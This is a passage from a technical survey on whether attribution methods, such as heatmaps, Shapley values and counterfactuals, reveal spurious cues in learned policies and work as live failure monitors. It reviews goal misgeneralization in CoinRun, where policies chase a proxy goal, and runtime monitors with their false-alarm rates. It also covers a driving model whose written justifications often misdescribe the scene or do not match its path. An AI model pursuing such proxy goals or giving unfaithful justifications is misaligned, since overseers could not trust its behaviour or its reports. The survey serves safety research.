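Confirming a suspected cue is much easier than discovering an unknown one, although people usually count both kinds of result as evidence that attribution detects spurious cues. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) designed a study around this difference in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, the images of one class always had an added hospital tag, stripe pattern or blurred background.

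They compared heatmaps using a similarity index on which 0.2 to 0.4 counts as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the hospital tag in the bone-age task:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that relies on the tag, tagged image: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
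| Clean model, tagged image: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Both models, untagged image: similarity of their maps to each other | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The top row shows that the methods find the tag when the inspector supplies a tagged image. The middle row shows that the maps also highlight the tag for a model that ignores it, which is a serious false-alarm problem. The bottom row represents an inspector who doesn't know about the tag and has only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this inspector. The figures support this conclusion less directly than Adebayo and colleagues suggest, since the two models' maps were only weakly similar for three of the four methods. But an inspector normally has one model and no clean copy to compare it with, so they wouldn't notice a difference between the maps.

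Their experiment with 200 people is more persuasive. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. Without a warning about spurious cues, the median rating for the defective model was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps, so the heatmaps raised some doubt but did not lead people to reject it. With a warning, the heatmap group's median was still 3. Only a method that tests the model's sensitivity to a concept named in advance brought the rating down to 2.

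To confirm that a model relies on a suspected cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing inputs that contain the cue and computing the attribution for the class it is tied to. They used a better test themselves to establish which models relied on the tag. They pasted the tag into images from other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the tag's class. They classed a model as reliant if this rate was above 85 per cent and as clean if it was below 10 per cent. Anyone who suspects a cue that can be pasted in or removed can run this test without a heatmap, and it avoids the false alarms in the table.

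An inspector trying to discover the cue has no such shortcut, and for some cues a heatmap has nothing to highlight. All the attribution methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the inspector knew about it. The brake lamp could be just as hard to detect, because it stays dark while the confused policy drives, and integrated gradients with a black baseline gives black pixels a score of 0.

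Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that the similarity measures are hard to interpret and that explanations can contain information people can't see. They trained 100 models with a spurious cue and 100 without, then trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of model it came from. On unfamiliar models and images of simple shapes, the classifier was right for 72 to 83 per cent of heatmaps, depending on the cue, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It also did well on images of the affected class without the cue.

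This shows that the failure lies partly in how people read heatmaps. The classifier cannot yet discover unknown cues, because Cardozo and colleagues had to plant each cue in 100 models to train the classifier to detect it. Both studies used image classifiers, so their error rates may not carry over to policies.

### When the heatmap is on the right object

A heatmap that highlights the right object does not rule out that the policy relies on the wrong cue. Experiments with CoinRun show why. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained policies on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so running right and going for the coin earned the same reward. When they then placed the coin at random, the policies still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

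A bright coin on the heatmap therefore doesn't show whether the policy is heading for the coin or using it as a sign that the end is near. In a numerical example from Hilton and colleagues, the estimated chance of success should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of a level comes into view, and a coin and a long wall always appear there together. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The estimates would be the same on every normal level, but the heatmaps would differ, and the estimates would differ too if someone moved the coin.

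The heatmap may also explain the wrong output. Hilton and colleagues attributed the network's estimate of success, but a separate output produces the actions. Langosco and colleagues found that these two parts of their CoinRun policies had learned different substitutes for the coin. A heatmap of the estimate could therefore look reassuring even if the actions depended on something else.

Even when the policy pursues the highlighted object, the heatmap does not show which of the object's properties matter. Langosco and colleagues trained a policy to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. A heatmap from training would have highlighted the yellow line whether the policy was following its colour or its shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces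 an apparent preference for shape to the colour channel that a policy happened to use to detect its goal. The channel used can vary with the random seed, so two policies with the same test results may behave differently when the object changes.

Finally, a heatmap that highlights the right object does not rule out that the policy also relies on other cues, as the undiscovered buzzsaw detectors show. Varying the training data addresses these problems more directly than inspecting heatmaps, but only for cues that someone has thought to vary. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a policy trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them everywhere.

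### Six cubes on a table

The problem persists in current robot learning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, trained a simulated two-armed robot to pick up a red cube and pass it from one arm to the other. Six other cubes lay in fixed positions throughout training. When they were removed for testing, the success rate of the standard policy, ACT, fell from 89 per cent to 23 per cent. The robot still touched the red cube in 87 per cent of trials, so reaching for the right object did not show that the policy ignored the other cubes.

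Their remedy, Causal-ACT, applies the graph method of de Haan and colleagues to the features of a standard image encoder:

| Policy | Success without the six cubes (%) |
|---|---|
| ACT | 23 |
| ACT, always six other cubes, varied in colour and position | 34 |
| ACT, one to six other cubes, all numbers equally likely | 91 |
| Causal-ACT with a random graph | 48 |
| Causal-ACT with the selected graph | 82 |

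Causal-ACT succeeded in 96 per cent of trials with the cubes present. Without them, its success rate was 88 per cent according to the paper's text but 82 per cent according to both of its results tables.

The improvement is large, but it is doubtful that the method found the true causes. The search for a graph used only 50 episodes, although the encoder produces 153,600 features. A random graph already doubled ACT's success rate, so part of the gain comes from training the policy to work with missing features. Chen and colleagues prove that the expert's decision rule can be well defined even when the features are not separate, but the proof does not show that 50 episodes are enough to identify which features the rule uses.

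The paper also does not specify where those episodes took place. Driving exposes a policy's reliance on the brake lamp, because the policy's own actions determine whether the lamp lights up, but reliance on cubes that never move is not exposed in this way. If the cubes were on the table during the search, a graph that relied on them would have earned as much reward as one that did not.

### From a failure back to the demonstrations

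A different approach is to ask which training examples produced a behaviour, without first identifying the cue. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes a method called CUPID that does this for robots trained by imitation. It relies on influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. The score of a demonstration ξ is

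Ψ(ξ) = average over test runs of [ R / H × Σ a ]

where R is 1 for a successful run and −1 for a failed one, and H is the number of steps. Each a estimates how much more likely one action in the run would become if one step of the demonstration had more weight, and the sum covers all pairs of steps. Demonstrations that encouraged the actions in failed runs get low scores. The developer removes them and retrains the policy.

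One test included a deliberate spurious cue. A robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. Both movements were equally common in the demonstrations, but each occurred more often with one background colour. When the background was white, the colour associated with horizontal pulling, the robot often pulled horizontally even though another book lay on top, and dropped the upper book. It succeeded in 44 per cent of 25 trials. After CUPID rebalanced the demonstrations, the retrained policy succeeded in 84 per cent. A competing method that learned to distinguish failed from successful scenes appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book instead of the background.

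With only 25 trials per policy, the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the retraining does test the scores experimentally. The method needed no prior information about the background. Adebayo and colleagues had found that ranking training examples works only if the inspector already knows which inputs to examine, and here the failed runs supplied those inputs.

However, the robot has to fail first. If every test scene had paired the white background with a book that should come out horizontally, there would have been no failures to trace. CUPID also returns only a list of demonstrations, so a person has to work out what they have in common. Scoring a full set of demonstrations takes about as much computation as training the policy, which is practical for an audit or an investigation but far too slow for a decision in progress.

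## Can attribution serve as a live monitor?

Tracing failures back to demonstrations is too slow for a live monitor, which must produce a result before the policy's next action takes effect. The monitor must also raise few false alarms, and it needs a threshold to turn a heatmap into a decision about whether to stop the robot. Because policies often fail in unfamiliar situations, the monitor must work on inputs unlike those used to set the threshold.

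### The time budget

For an Atari policy that receives the screen as 84 × 84 pixels, covering the frame with one 5 × 5 patch at a time takes 17 × 17 = 289 reruns of the policy, with the last patches hanging over the edge. Atari policies usually choose an action on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 60 frames a second. That is 15 decisions a second, or 67 milliseconds per decision. If the reruns happen one after another, each can take at most 0.23 milliseconds for the attribution map to be finished in that time.

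Measured run-times are much longer. When Huber and colleagues tuned their saliency methods, they accepted only settings that produced a map within three seconds, enough time for the policy to make 45 decisions. With patches of 2 × 2 pixels, a map took 2.8 seconds, or about 1.6 milliseconds for each of its 1,764 patches. At that rate, the 289 larger patches would take 0.46 seconds, or nearly seven decisions. The time limit also made the maps worse, because it ruled out single-pixel patches, which took almost 11 seconds per map. Those patches scored 6.76 on the combined insertion measure, compared with 2.33 for the 2 × 2 patches.

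Sending all 289 altered frames through the network in one batch shortens the wait. The amount of arithmetic stays the same, so the time saved depends on how much of the processor a single frame leaves idle. Batching can save a lot of time with a small Atari network, which leaves most of the processor idle. With a robot policy that has billions of parameters, it may save much less because a single input may already keep the processor busy.

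Gradient methods need far fewer runs. A plain gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. SmoothGrad averages the gradients for several noisy copies of the input, so using 20 copies takes 20 forward and 20 backward passes. Learned approximations such as FastSVERL need only a single pass, but nothing guarantees their accuracy in unfamiliar states, where correct scores matter most for monitoring.

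Attention weights require almost no extra computation because the model computes them anyway. *Beyond the Beep* (2026) describes a collision-warning model for cars that produces heatmaps from the attention weights of a single pass. The developer only has to switch off FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention that does not expose the weights. The heatmaps accompany the model's collision warnings but do not help trigger them.

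Time limits therefore don't rule out attribution, but for fast policies they favour gradients and attention weights, which show little about how the policy would respond to larger changes. A language-model agent that can pause before each tool call has time for some reruns.

### How many alarms are real?

Suppose a monitor checks consecutive three-second windows, and one window in 1,000 leads to a failure. The monitor detects 90 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of normal windows. Out of 100,000 windows, 100 lead to failures and the monitor catches 90 of them. The other 99,900 windows produce 999 false alarms, so 90 of the 1,089 alarms are real, or about 8 per cent. An operator would get about one real alarm and twelve false ones per hour.

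Even if the monitor caught every failure, its precision, the share of alarms that are real, would rise only to 9 per cent. For half of the alarms to be real at 90 per cent detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09 per cent. Precision also depends on how common failures are. Most published tests contain many failures, so their precision figures are much higher than the same monitor would achieve in ordinary operation.

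The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what an alarm does. Twelve an hour may be acceptable if each one slows a warehouse robot for a second, but they are unacceptable if each one makes a car brake hard in traffic.

### Saliency maps as alarm signals

The first monitors of this kind passed the heatmap to another program instead of showing it to a person. Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, worked with PilotNet, a network that steers a car from camera images. They trained a second network of the same design to predict the size of PilotNet's steering error from its saliency map for each frame. They made the training maps with a weakly trained version of PilotNet so that the second network would have enough errors to learn from.

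They counted a steering error of more than five degrees as unsafe. At steering-wheel angles of up to 30 degrees, the second network caught 42 per cent of unsafe errors when given saliency maps and 18 per cent when given camera images. The figures were 56 and 51 per cent between 30 and 60 degrees, and 68 per cent for both inputs in sharper turns. The maps helped most when the car was driving nearly straight. But these figures are hard to judge because Mohseni and colleagues gave no false-alarm rate, and a monitor that raised an alarm on every frame would catch all the errors.

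Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, set an explicit threshold and counted false alarms. Their tool makes a SmoothGrad map of every frame and reduces it to a single number in one of three ways:

- the average brightness of the map;
- the average change since the previous map;
- the error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then rebuilds it. It learns to do this on maps from normal driving and does it badly on unusual ones.

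The best version of the tool takes the highest number in each one-second window and raises an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold that only 5 per cent of normal windows should exceed.

The test of ThirdEye used 349 failures in a simulator in which a network steers a car around a track. About a third of the failures came from weather or darkness that the network had not encountered in training, and the rest from faults deliberately introduced into its training. Using the change between maps, ThirdEye caught 99 per cent of the failures up to three seconds ahead, and 44 per cent of its alarms were real. SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that uses only the camera images, caught 86 per cent, and 31 per cent of its alarms were real.

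These results show that saliency maps can help predict failures, but the prediction may not depend on where the saliency falls. Averaging a map over all its pixels discards location. Averaging the change between two maps does too, at least in the formula that Stocco and colleagues give, because the average of the pixel-by-pixel differences equals the difference between the two maps' averages. If the saliency moved from the road to the trees and its total stayed the same, the average saliency would not change and the average difference would be zero.

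They expected saliency to be weaker and more scattered during bad driving, but their alarm goes off when the average brightness is unusually high. It still caught 89 per cent of the failures. A number computed from a heatmap can therefore predict failure without identifying the cause. An engineer who knew only that the score had crossed its threshold would not know which part of the scene had misled the network, or whether any part had.

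### Monitors that need no explanation

For predicting failures, attribution has to be judged against simpler signals. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) introduced SelfOracle, which applies an autoencoder directly to the camera images. Its alarm score is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the reconstructed ones. The monitor averages this score over several frames so that a single odd image does not set it off.

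To choose the threshold, Stocco and Calzana fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the errors from normal driving. The threshold is

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

where F(x) is the share of normal errors that the curve places below x, and ε is the false-alarm rate the developer will accept. In their example the curve has shape 15 and rate 392, so the average error is 15/392, or about 0.038. With ε = 0.01 the threshold is about 0.065. Nobody has to collect examples of failures, which is a major advantage because the most dangerous ones may never have happened before.

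They tested SelfOracle with three driving networks on three simulated tracks. Its best version gave these results:

| Accepted false-alarm rate | False alarms in normal conditions (%) | False alarms in unfamiliar conditions (%) | Failures caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 | 11.9 | 77 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 5.2 | 56 |

The paper's introduction pairs the 77 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent in normal driving, but the results table gives 4.6 per cent at that setting. With either threshold, the false-alarm rate stayed within its intended limit in familiar conditions but exceeded it in rain, snow, fog or darkness. Nearly 6 per cent of the windows in the test in unfamiliar conditions led to failures, and 28 per cent of the alarms at the looser setting were real. If one window in 1,000 led to a failure, fewer than 2 per cent of the alarms would be real, even at the false-alarm rate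 of normal driving.

SelfOracle also predicted failures about as well six seconds ahead as it did shortly before they happened. Stocco and Calzana advise caution about this result, because the simulated weather changed gradually and was always somewhat abnormal. The monitor may just have been detecting bad weather, in which the car was more likely to crash. Like ThirdEye, SelfOracle can give a useful warning without identifying why the network is about to fail.

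Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, later compared both monitors with measures of uncertainty. An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points, and the alarm score is how much their steering angles disagree. Dropout gets a similar measure from one network by running it repeatedly with random neurons switched off. The comparison covered 265 failures from the same kinds of simulation as the ThirdEye study:

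| Monitor | Precision (%) | Failures caught (%) | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 24 | 88 | see below |
| SelfOracle | 60 | 79 | 12.8 |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 37 | 92 | 13.6 |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78 | 94 | 2.5 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96 | 94 | 17.7 |

Grewal and colleagues found that SelfOracle did better than ThirdEye on the combined score that both studies used, reversing the 2022 result. They used each monitor's best threshold and matched the windows to the actual frame rate of each recording, whereas the earlier study had always used 15 frames. If such choices can reverse the ranking, neither study is strong evidence for which of the two monitors is better. On average, the ensembles clearly outperformed both. But in the most severe weather and darkness, SelfOracle beat the ensemble of five networks on the combined score, while the ensemble of 50 caught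 every failure without a false alarm.

ThirdEye was also 105 times slower than the ensembles. Grewal and colleagues do not give the ensemble size, but the figures imply that ThirdEye took somewhere between 0.26 and 1.9 seconds per image without using a graphics card. The simulator in the SelfOracle study recorded 10 to 13 frames a second, so ThirdEye could not have kept up even at the faster speed. A graphics card would speed up ThirdEye, but it would speed up the ensembles too.

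Saliency kept an advantage over SelfOracle only when the fault was in the driving network and the weather was normal. ThirdEye caught 95 per cent of those failures and SelfOracle caught 57 per cent. This makes sense, because SelfOracle checks only the images, and images of an ordinary road look normal. But an ensemble of ten networks also caught 95 per cent of these failures and raised no false alarms. Those networks were apparently copies without the fault, run on recordings of the faulty network, so their disagreement did not measure the faulty network's own uncertainty, and they too predicted its failures without explaining them.

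### Current robot policies

Newer failure detectors for robots mostly use signals other than attribution. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes several for vision-language-action models. One learns from runs labelled as successes or failures, another looks for outliers in the network's internal features and for inconsistent plans, and a third infers the robot's progress from the model's internal activations. Sentinel, a system described in Agia's thesis, needs no examples of failure. Many robot policies plan a short sequence of actions at a time, and each new plan overlaps with the last. Sentinel treats a large disagreement between overlapping plans as a sign of erratic behaviour. A vision-language model separately checks whether the task is progressing, since a robot can also fail while moving smoothly and consistently.

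All these detectors check the robot repeatedly, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows with every check. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per window has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent windows, which is five minutes of three-second windows. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, instead limit the false-alarm rate for a whole episode. They start from a barrier certificate, a function B that gives every state a danger score. The score is at least 1 in any unsafe state and should not rise on average while the policy acts. If both conditions hold everywhere, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting score.

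Since B is itself learned from data, it may be wrong in a new environment. The monitor tests it by keeping a running product:

Mₜ = (1 + λ₀δ₁) × (1 + λ₁δ₂) × … × (1 + λₜ₋₁δₜ)

Each δ is the change in the danger score at one step. Each λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts to that change, and its value may depend only on what has already happened. The alarm goes off when M reaches 1/α. If the certificate is valid, the probability of an alarm during an episode is at most α, however often the monitor checks. With α = 0.05, the alarm level is 20. If λ is 10 and the danger score rises by 0.05 at every step, M grows by half each step and passes 20 on the eighth.

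This guarantee doesn't depend on a sample of normal driving, so unfamiliar conditions cannot undermine it as they undermined SelfOracle's threshold. However, its meaning is narrower, because an alarm is evidence that the certificate no longer fits the robot's behaviour, and a robot can be in danger before enough evidence has built up. Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on a vision-language-action policy, with a predefined intervention triggered by the alarm. It reduced the number of unsafe runs and added only 0.43 milliseconds per step.

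Yu and colleagues built a monitor that does use an explanation, though in words instead of attribution scores. Before it outputs a path, NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 1.5 writes a short justification, such as slowing down because the light is red. The monitor checks whether the path matches the manoeuvre described. They first judged 150 justifications by hand and found a third of them unreliable, mostly because the model described something that was not in the scene. Of the 100 reliable ones, 26 did not match the path.

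Seven of these 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a warning sign, but even a perfect detector of mismatches would have missed two of the nine unsafe paths and flagged 19 safe ones. The best automatic monitor reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and the share of mismatches caught) of 0.65 to 0.82, depending on which language model compared the words with the path. In live use, the monitor would also have to handle the unreliable justifications, which people removed by hand for this test.

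Some recent safety software includes attribution. In *SafeRL-Lite*, Mishra, Phung and colleagues (2025) offer real-time SHAP values and gradient maps for a policy that balances a pole on a moving cart. They give no run-times and do not test the scores as an alarm. A separate rule provides the safety mechanism by checking the cart's speed and blocking actions that would break the limit. Cart speed ranked third among the four inputs by SHAP value, so someone watching the highest-scoring inputs would have missed the one that the safety rule checks. The scores measure each input's influence on the policy's value estimates, and an input can be critical for safety without influencing those estimates much.

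### The human overseer

Heatmaps might still help the person who has to decide what to do about an alarm, though early user studies give limited support for this. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested how well 124 people understood a policy that played a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars showing the kinds of reward the policy expected, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the policy significantly better than the group that saw neither.

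Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, showed people video summaries of Pac-Man policies. Summaries of important moments improved people's understanding, but adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most comparisons. In their later benchmark, Huber and colleagues took this as a sign that simply displaying saliency maps may not be a good way to explain a policy to users. They also warned that user studies alone may measure how convincing a map looks instead of how well it matches the policy's reasoning.

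More recent work has still not shown that explanations which help people understand a policy also help them supervise it. *Beyond the Beep* evaluates its heatmaps by how often they point to the part of the road that people marked as dangerous, which would happen 11.5 per cent of the time by chance. A heatmap can do well on this test without making a driver brake any sooner. It could even do well when the warning is false, by pointing to a car that looks threatening but is about to turn away.

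The people in the Pac-Man study also did not face the time pressure of a live alarm. Stocco and colleagues consider three seconds enough warning to prevent a failure at 30 miles per hour. A driver who spends one of those seconds studying a heatmap has lost a third of the warning. A remote operator who can stop a slow robot first has time to study the map, which might help them decide whether the robot can safely continue. To test whether heatmaps help in live monitoring, researchers would have to give operators a realistic deadline and mix of alarms, with perhaps one in twelve real, and compare their decisions with and without the map.

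## How can one check what the policy would have done in a different situation?

To find out what a policy would have done in a different situation, one can construct that situation and observe how the policy responds. A heatmap does not show this, and the impossibility theorem rules out many ways of inferring it from attribution scores. Constructing the situation is difficult because one change usually causes others. For example, removing an obstacle from a warehouse also turns off the warning lamp, and it may change what the robot sees and does afterwards. The available checks differ mainly in how many of these consequences they include.

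### Changing an input or a simulator

The check that takes the least compute is to change one input and rerun the policy once. The result is exact, but the changed input may describe a situation that never occurs, such as a lit lamp in an empty aisle.

An experimenter can change the state of a simulator, as Atrey and colleagues did with Atari games, and the simulator then computes the consequences. For the braking robot, this requires a simulator that reproduces the link between the obstacle and the lamp. If the policy uses a memory of earlier observations, the experimenter also has to restart the simulation early enough for that memory to match the changed scene.

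Even a good simulator can be wrong about a particular occasion. Suppose the lamp failed, as it does one time in a hundred, and the robot drove into a cart. An investigator wants to know whether it would have braked for a pallet. If the simulator draws new random numbers, the lamp works in about 99 of 100 reruns and the robot brakes. But in the actual accident the lamp had failed, and replacing the cart with a pallet would not have changed that, so the robot would not have braked. A simulator that saves its random numbers can reproduce the failure. After a real accident, the investigator has to infer from the evidence which chance events took place.

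### Drawing an altered observation

When a policy takes images as input and nobody can edit the underlying state, a neural network can generate the altered image. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) does this for Atari policies, looking for a frame that differs as little as possible from the real one but makes the policy choose another action. In its Space Invaders example, a policy that moved left and fired would have moved right if one enemy had been missing.

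Their method compresses the frame into 16 numbers with an encoder. A second network tries to guess the policy's action probabilities from these numbers, and the encoder learns to make the guess impossible. A generator then redraws the frame from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities, so it has to take every detail that matters for the action from the probabilities. To alter a frame, the method starts at z₀, a compressed version of the policy's internal activations, and searches for a point z that minimises

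‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(a′ | z))

The first term grows as z moves away from the actual situation, and the second falls as the desired action a′ becomes more likely. The generator combines the action probabilities at z with the original 16 numbers and draws the result.

Olson and colleagues asked people who were not experts in machine learning to identify which of two Space Invaders policies was flawed. The flawed policy could not see its own ship, but it scored about as well as the normal one and looked no different in play. People identified it more successfully with the generated frames than with either no explanation or the most similar real frames from 25 million steps of play.

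However, nothing in this method forces the policy to choose a′ when it sees the finished frame. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, fed the frames back to the policies to find out. They compared them with frames from their own method, which treats all states where the policy takes the same action as one family of images and learns to translate between families, much as other networks turn pictures of horses into zebras. The table shows how often the policy took the intended action:

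| Policy | Olson and colleagues' frames (%) | Huber and colleagues' frames (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, trained on the normal score | 28 | 59 |
| Pac-Man, rewarded only for power pills | 20 | 49 |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for surviving | 20 | 46 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 18 | 70 |
| Space Invaders, unable to see its ship | 17 | 53 |

The Pac-Man policies had five actions and the Space Invaders policies had six. A policy that acted at random would choose the intended action 20 or 17 per cent of the time, respectively, and most of the older method's results are no better than that. The test may understate how well both methods work, because the policies use four successive frames to detect motion and Huber and colleagues gave them four copies of the same frame.

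A generated frame can also be visibly wrong. Saulières reproduces one from the older method that is meant to show when Ms. Pac-Man would move left, but Ms. Pac-Man is missing from it. Running the policy on each generated frame and discarding those that do not produce the intended action would remove many of the bad explanations and take very little computation. The policy would take the intended action on all the remaining frames, though some might still show scenes that could never occur.

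In a further study, Huber and colleagues asked people which objects mattered most to the three Pac-Man policies. They averaged 1.65 out of three points with the new frames, 1.18 with the older ones and 0.8 with none. The new frames helped people identify the important objects, but neither kind of frame helped them choose the policy that would score more or survive longer.

### Goals, plans and positions out of reach

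Gajcin and Dusparic object that these methods explain a policy as if it were an image classifier. In their example, a driverless taxi takes a longer route because it is going to collect a second passenger. The useful counterfactual is that the taxi would have taken the short route if its goal had been to deliver the first passenger, and no change to the camera image can express this. They would also allow changes to the priority of competing objectives such as speed and safety, to outside events and to social expectations. The behaviour to be explained may also be larger than one action, since a passenger is more likely to ask why the car chose this route than why it turned the wheel by one degree.

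How serious this objection is depends on how the policy represents its goal. If the goal is a separate input, like the target angle that Remman and colleagues gave their robot arm, an experimenter can change it like any other input. If the goal is only implicit in the trained parameters, changing it means changing the policy itself, so the experimenter would have to train a new policy or alter the network to find out what it does.

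Gajcin and Dusparic also point out that two states can look alike even when one is hard or impossible to reach from the other. They asked an existing method for a chess position in which a certain move from c4 to c8 would be best. It returned a position very similar to the original, but no sequence of legal moves leads from one to the other, so it is useless as advice to a player who wants to get there. This matters less to an auditor, who can still learn from the position which piece affected the choice, as long as the policy might meet that position in another game. Gajcin and Dusparic want distance to reflect how many steps separate two states, but they note that searching all possible paths would take too much computation in large environments.

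### Recovering the noise

With a structural causal model, one can work out the consequences of a change without a simulator, while keeping the chance events of the original occasion. One first uses the observations to infer the noise, meaning the outside influences that the equations don't explain. One then sets one variable to its new value and solves the equations again with the same noise. In the accident, the obstacle was near and the lamp was dark, so the lamp must have been broken. If a pallet replaces the cart, the lamp is still broken, the score is still 2, and the robot does not brake.

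Wang and colleagues built an attribution method on this calculation. The user supplies the causal graph, which specifies the variables that directly affect each other, and the method learns the equations from recordings of the policy at work. It assumes additive noise:

V = f(direct causes of V) + U

The noise U is then simply the observed value minus the predicted one. The importance of feature i for the action a is

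wᵢ = |A(sᵢ + δ) − a| / δ

where A(sᵢ + δ) is the action the policy would have taken on this occasion if the feature had been larger by δ and its effects on the other features had followed. Wang and colleagues average the results for an increase and a decrease.

The method reports the absolute value of the effect, so the importance score doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the action. In a toy model from the paper, a very small increase in one feature directly raises the action at a rate of 1 per unit, but it also changes a second feature, which lowers the action at a rate of about 6.9 per unit. The total effect is about −5.9 per unit, opposite in sign to the direct effect, and the method reports an importance of 5.9.

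In Wang and colleagues' irrigation example, the policy waters less when humidity is high and more when the crop is heavier. They report that their method gives humidity a higher importance than a saliency map does, because it includes humidity's indirect effect through crop weight. Judging from the equations in their appendix, the difference should be small. On the day they analyse, the direct effect is about −0.60 units of irrigation per unit of humidity. If irrigation on the previous day was between 0 and 1, the indirect effect is between −0.01 and +0.03, so it could even make the total effect slightly smaller in magnitude. Any large gap would have to come from errors in the learned equations.

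The method can also score precipitation, which the policy never observes. Each unit of precipitation raises humidity by 0.7, so its effect on irrigation is about 0.7 times that of humidity, or 0.42. No method that only changes the policy's inputs could produce this score.

Wang and colleagues measure importance over time by connecting copies of the graph, one for each time step, and following a change from an earlier step to the present. This assumes that the equations are the same at every step. In Blackjack, an earlier decision to draw a card mattered more the closer it was to the action being explained. A change to the player's total mattered about equally at every step, since an extra point stays in the hand. These scores explain a later action, not the result of the game.

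In blackjack, adding one point to the player's hand usually doesn't change the choice between drawing and stopping, so the formula gave the hand an importance of 0 at most steps, although the policy depends on it heavily. Wang and colleagues therefore offer a second version that measures the change in Q, but they recommend it only as a supplement, because a feature can change the value of every action without affecting the choice.

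In a third test, a car had to reach a stopping point as fast as possible. Its policy used only the remaining distance, so a saliency map would give the distance already covered a score of 0. The causal method gave both distances the same importance, which peaked at 0.502 around when the car switched from accelerating to braking.

The fourth test, Lunar Lander, was the most complex, with eight numbers describing a spacecraft. The causal scores were similar to the saliency scores except for the craft's position and angle, which also affect whether its legs touch the ground. The causal method therefore added the least in the environment closest to a realistic control task.

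Wang and colleagues judged these results by comparing them with saliency maps and with intuition. Because every environment was a simulator, they could have run a stricter test by changing the feature in the simulator and checking whether the policy took the predicted action. Their method also learns an approximation of the policy from its recorded actions, although running the policy itself would give its exact response.

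*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) criticises the method as limited to unusual cases with abstract states. Wang and colleagues concede that it may not work on images, where the variables in the graph would first have to be extracted from thousands of pixels.

### Shapley values that follow the causal order

Causal Shapley values apply the same idea to shared credit. They use a different definition of what the model outputs when only the features in a set C are known:

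v(C) = E[ f(X) | do(X_C = x_C) ]

The do() notation means that someone sets those features from outside. Their effects follow, but the features that cause them stay as they were.

For the braking robot, suppose again that an obstacle is near half the time and the lamp always works. The average score is 2.5. Placing an obstacle also lights the lamp, so the score is 5. Lighting the lamp by hand does not produce an obstacle, so the average score is 4, with 3 from the lamp and an average of 1 from the obstacle. Placing an obstacle and lighting the lamp by hand gives a score of 5.

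The obstacle therefore adds 2.5 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, for an average of 1.75. The lamp adds 1.5 if first and nothing if second, for an average of 0.75. With independent replacement, the obstacle scored 1 and the lamp 1.5, so half of the lamp's credit has moved to the obstacle that lit it. Asymmetric Shapley values count only the orders in which causes precede their effects, which gives the obstacle 2.5 and the lamp 0.

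These scores suit an investigator who wants to know what in the warehouse led to the braking. They could mislead an auditor, because the obstacle now has the higher score even though the robot will not brake for it once the bulb burns out.

Remman and colleagues met a similar problem in their comparison on the robot arm. They had to arrange its eight inputs in a causal order:

1. the target angle of the lever
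2. the three joint angles
3. the gripper's opening and its two distances from the lever
4. the lever's current angle

The target angle causes none of the other inputs, but the software required it to have a place in the causal order. The angle's score was about the same with and without that order, so this requirement probably did little harm.

The shift of credit from the two distances to the joints was clearest while the arm was pulling the lever. In that phase, the method that assumes independent inputs gave the distances over half of the credit for three of the four actions. Remman and colleagues prefer the causal scores because the policy controls the joints.

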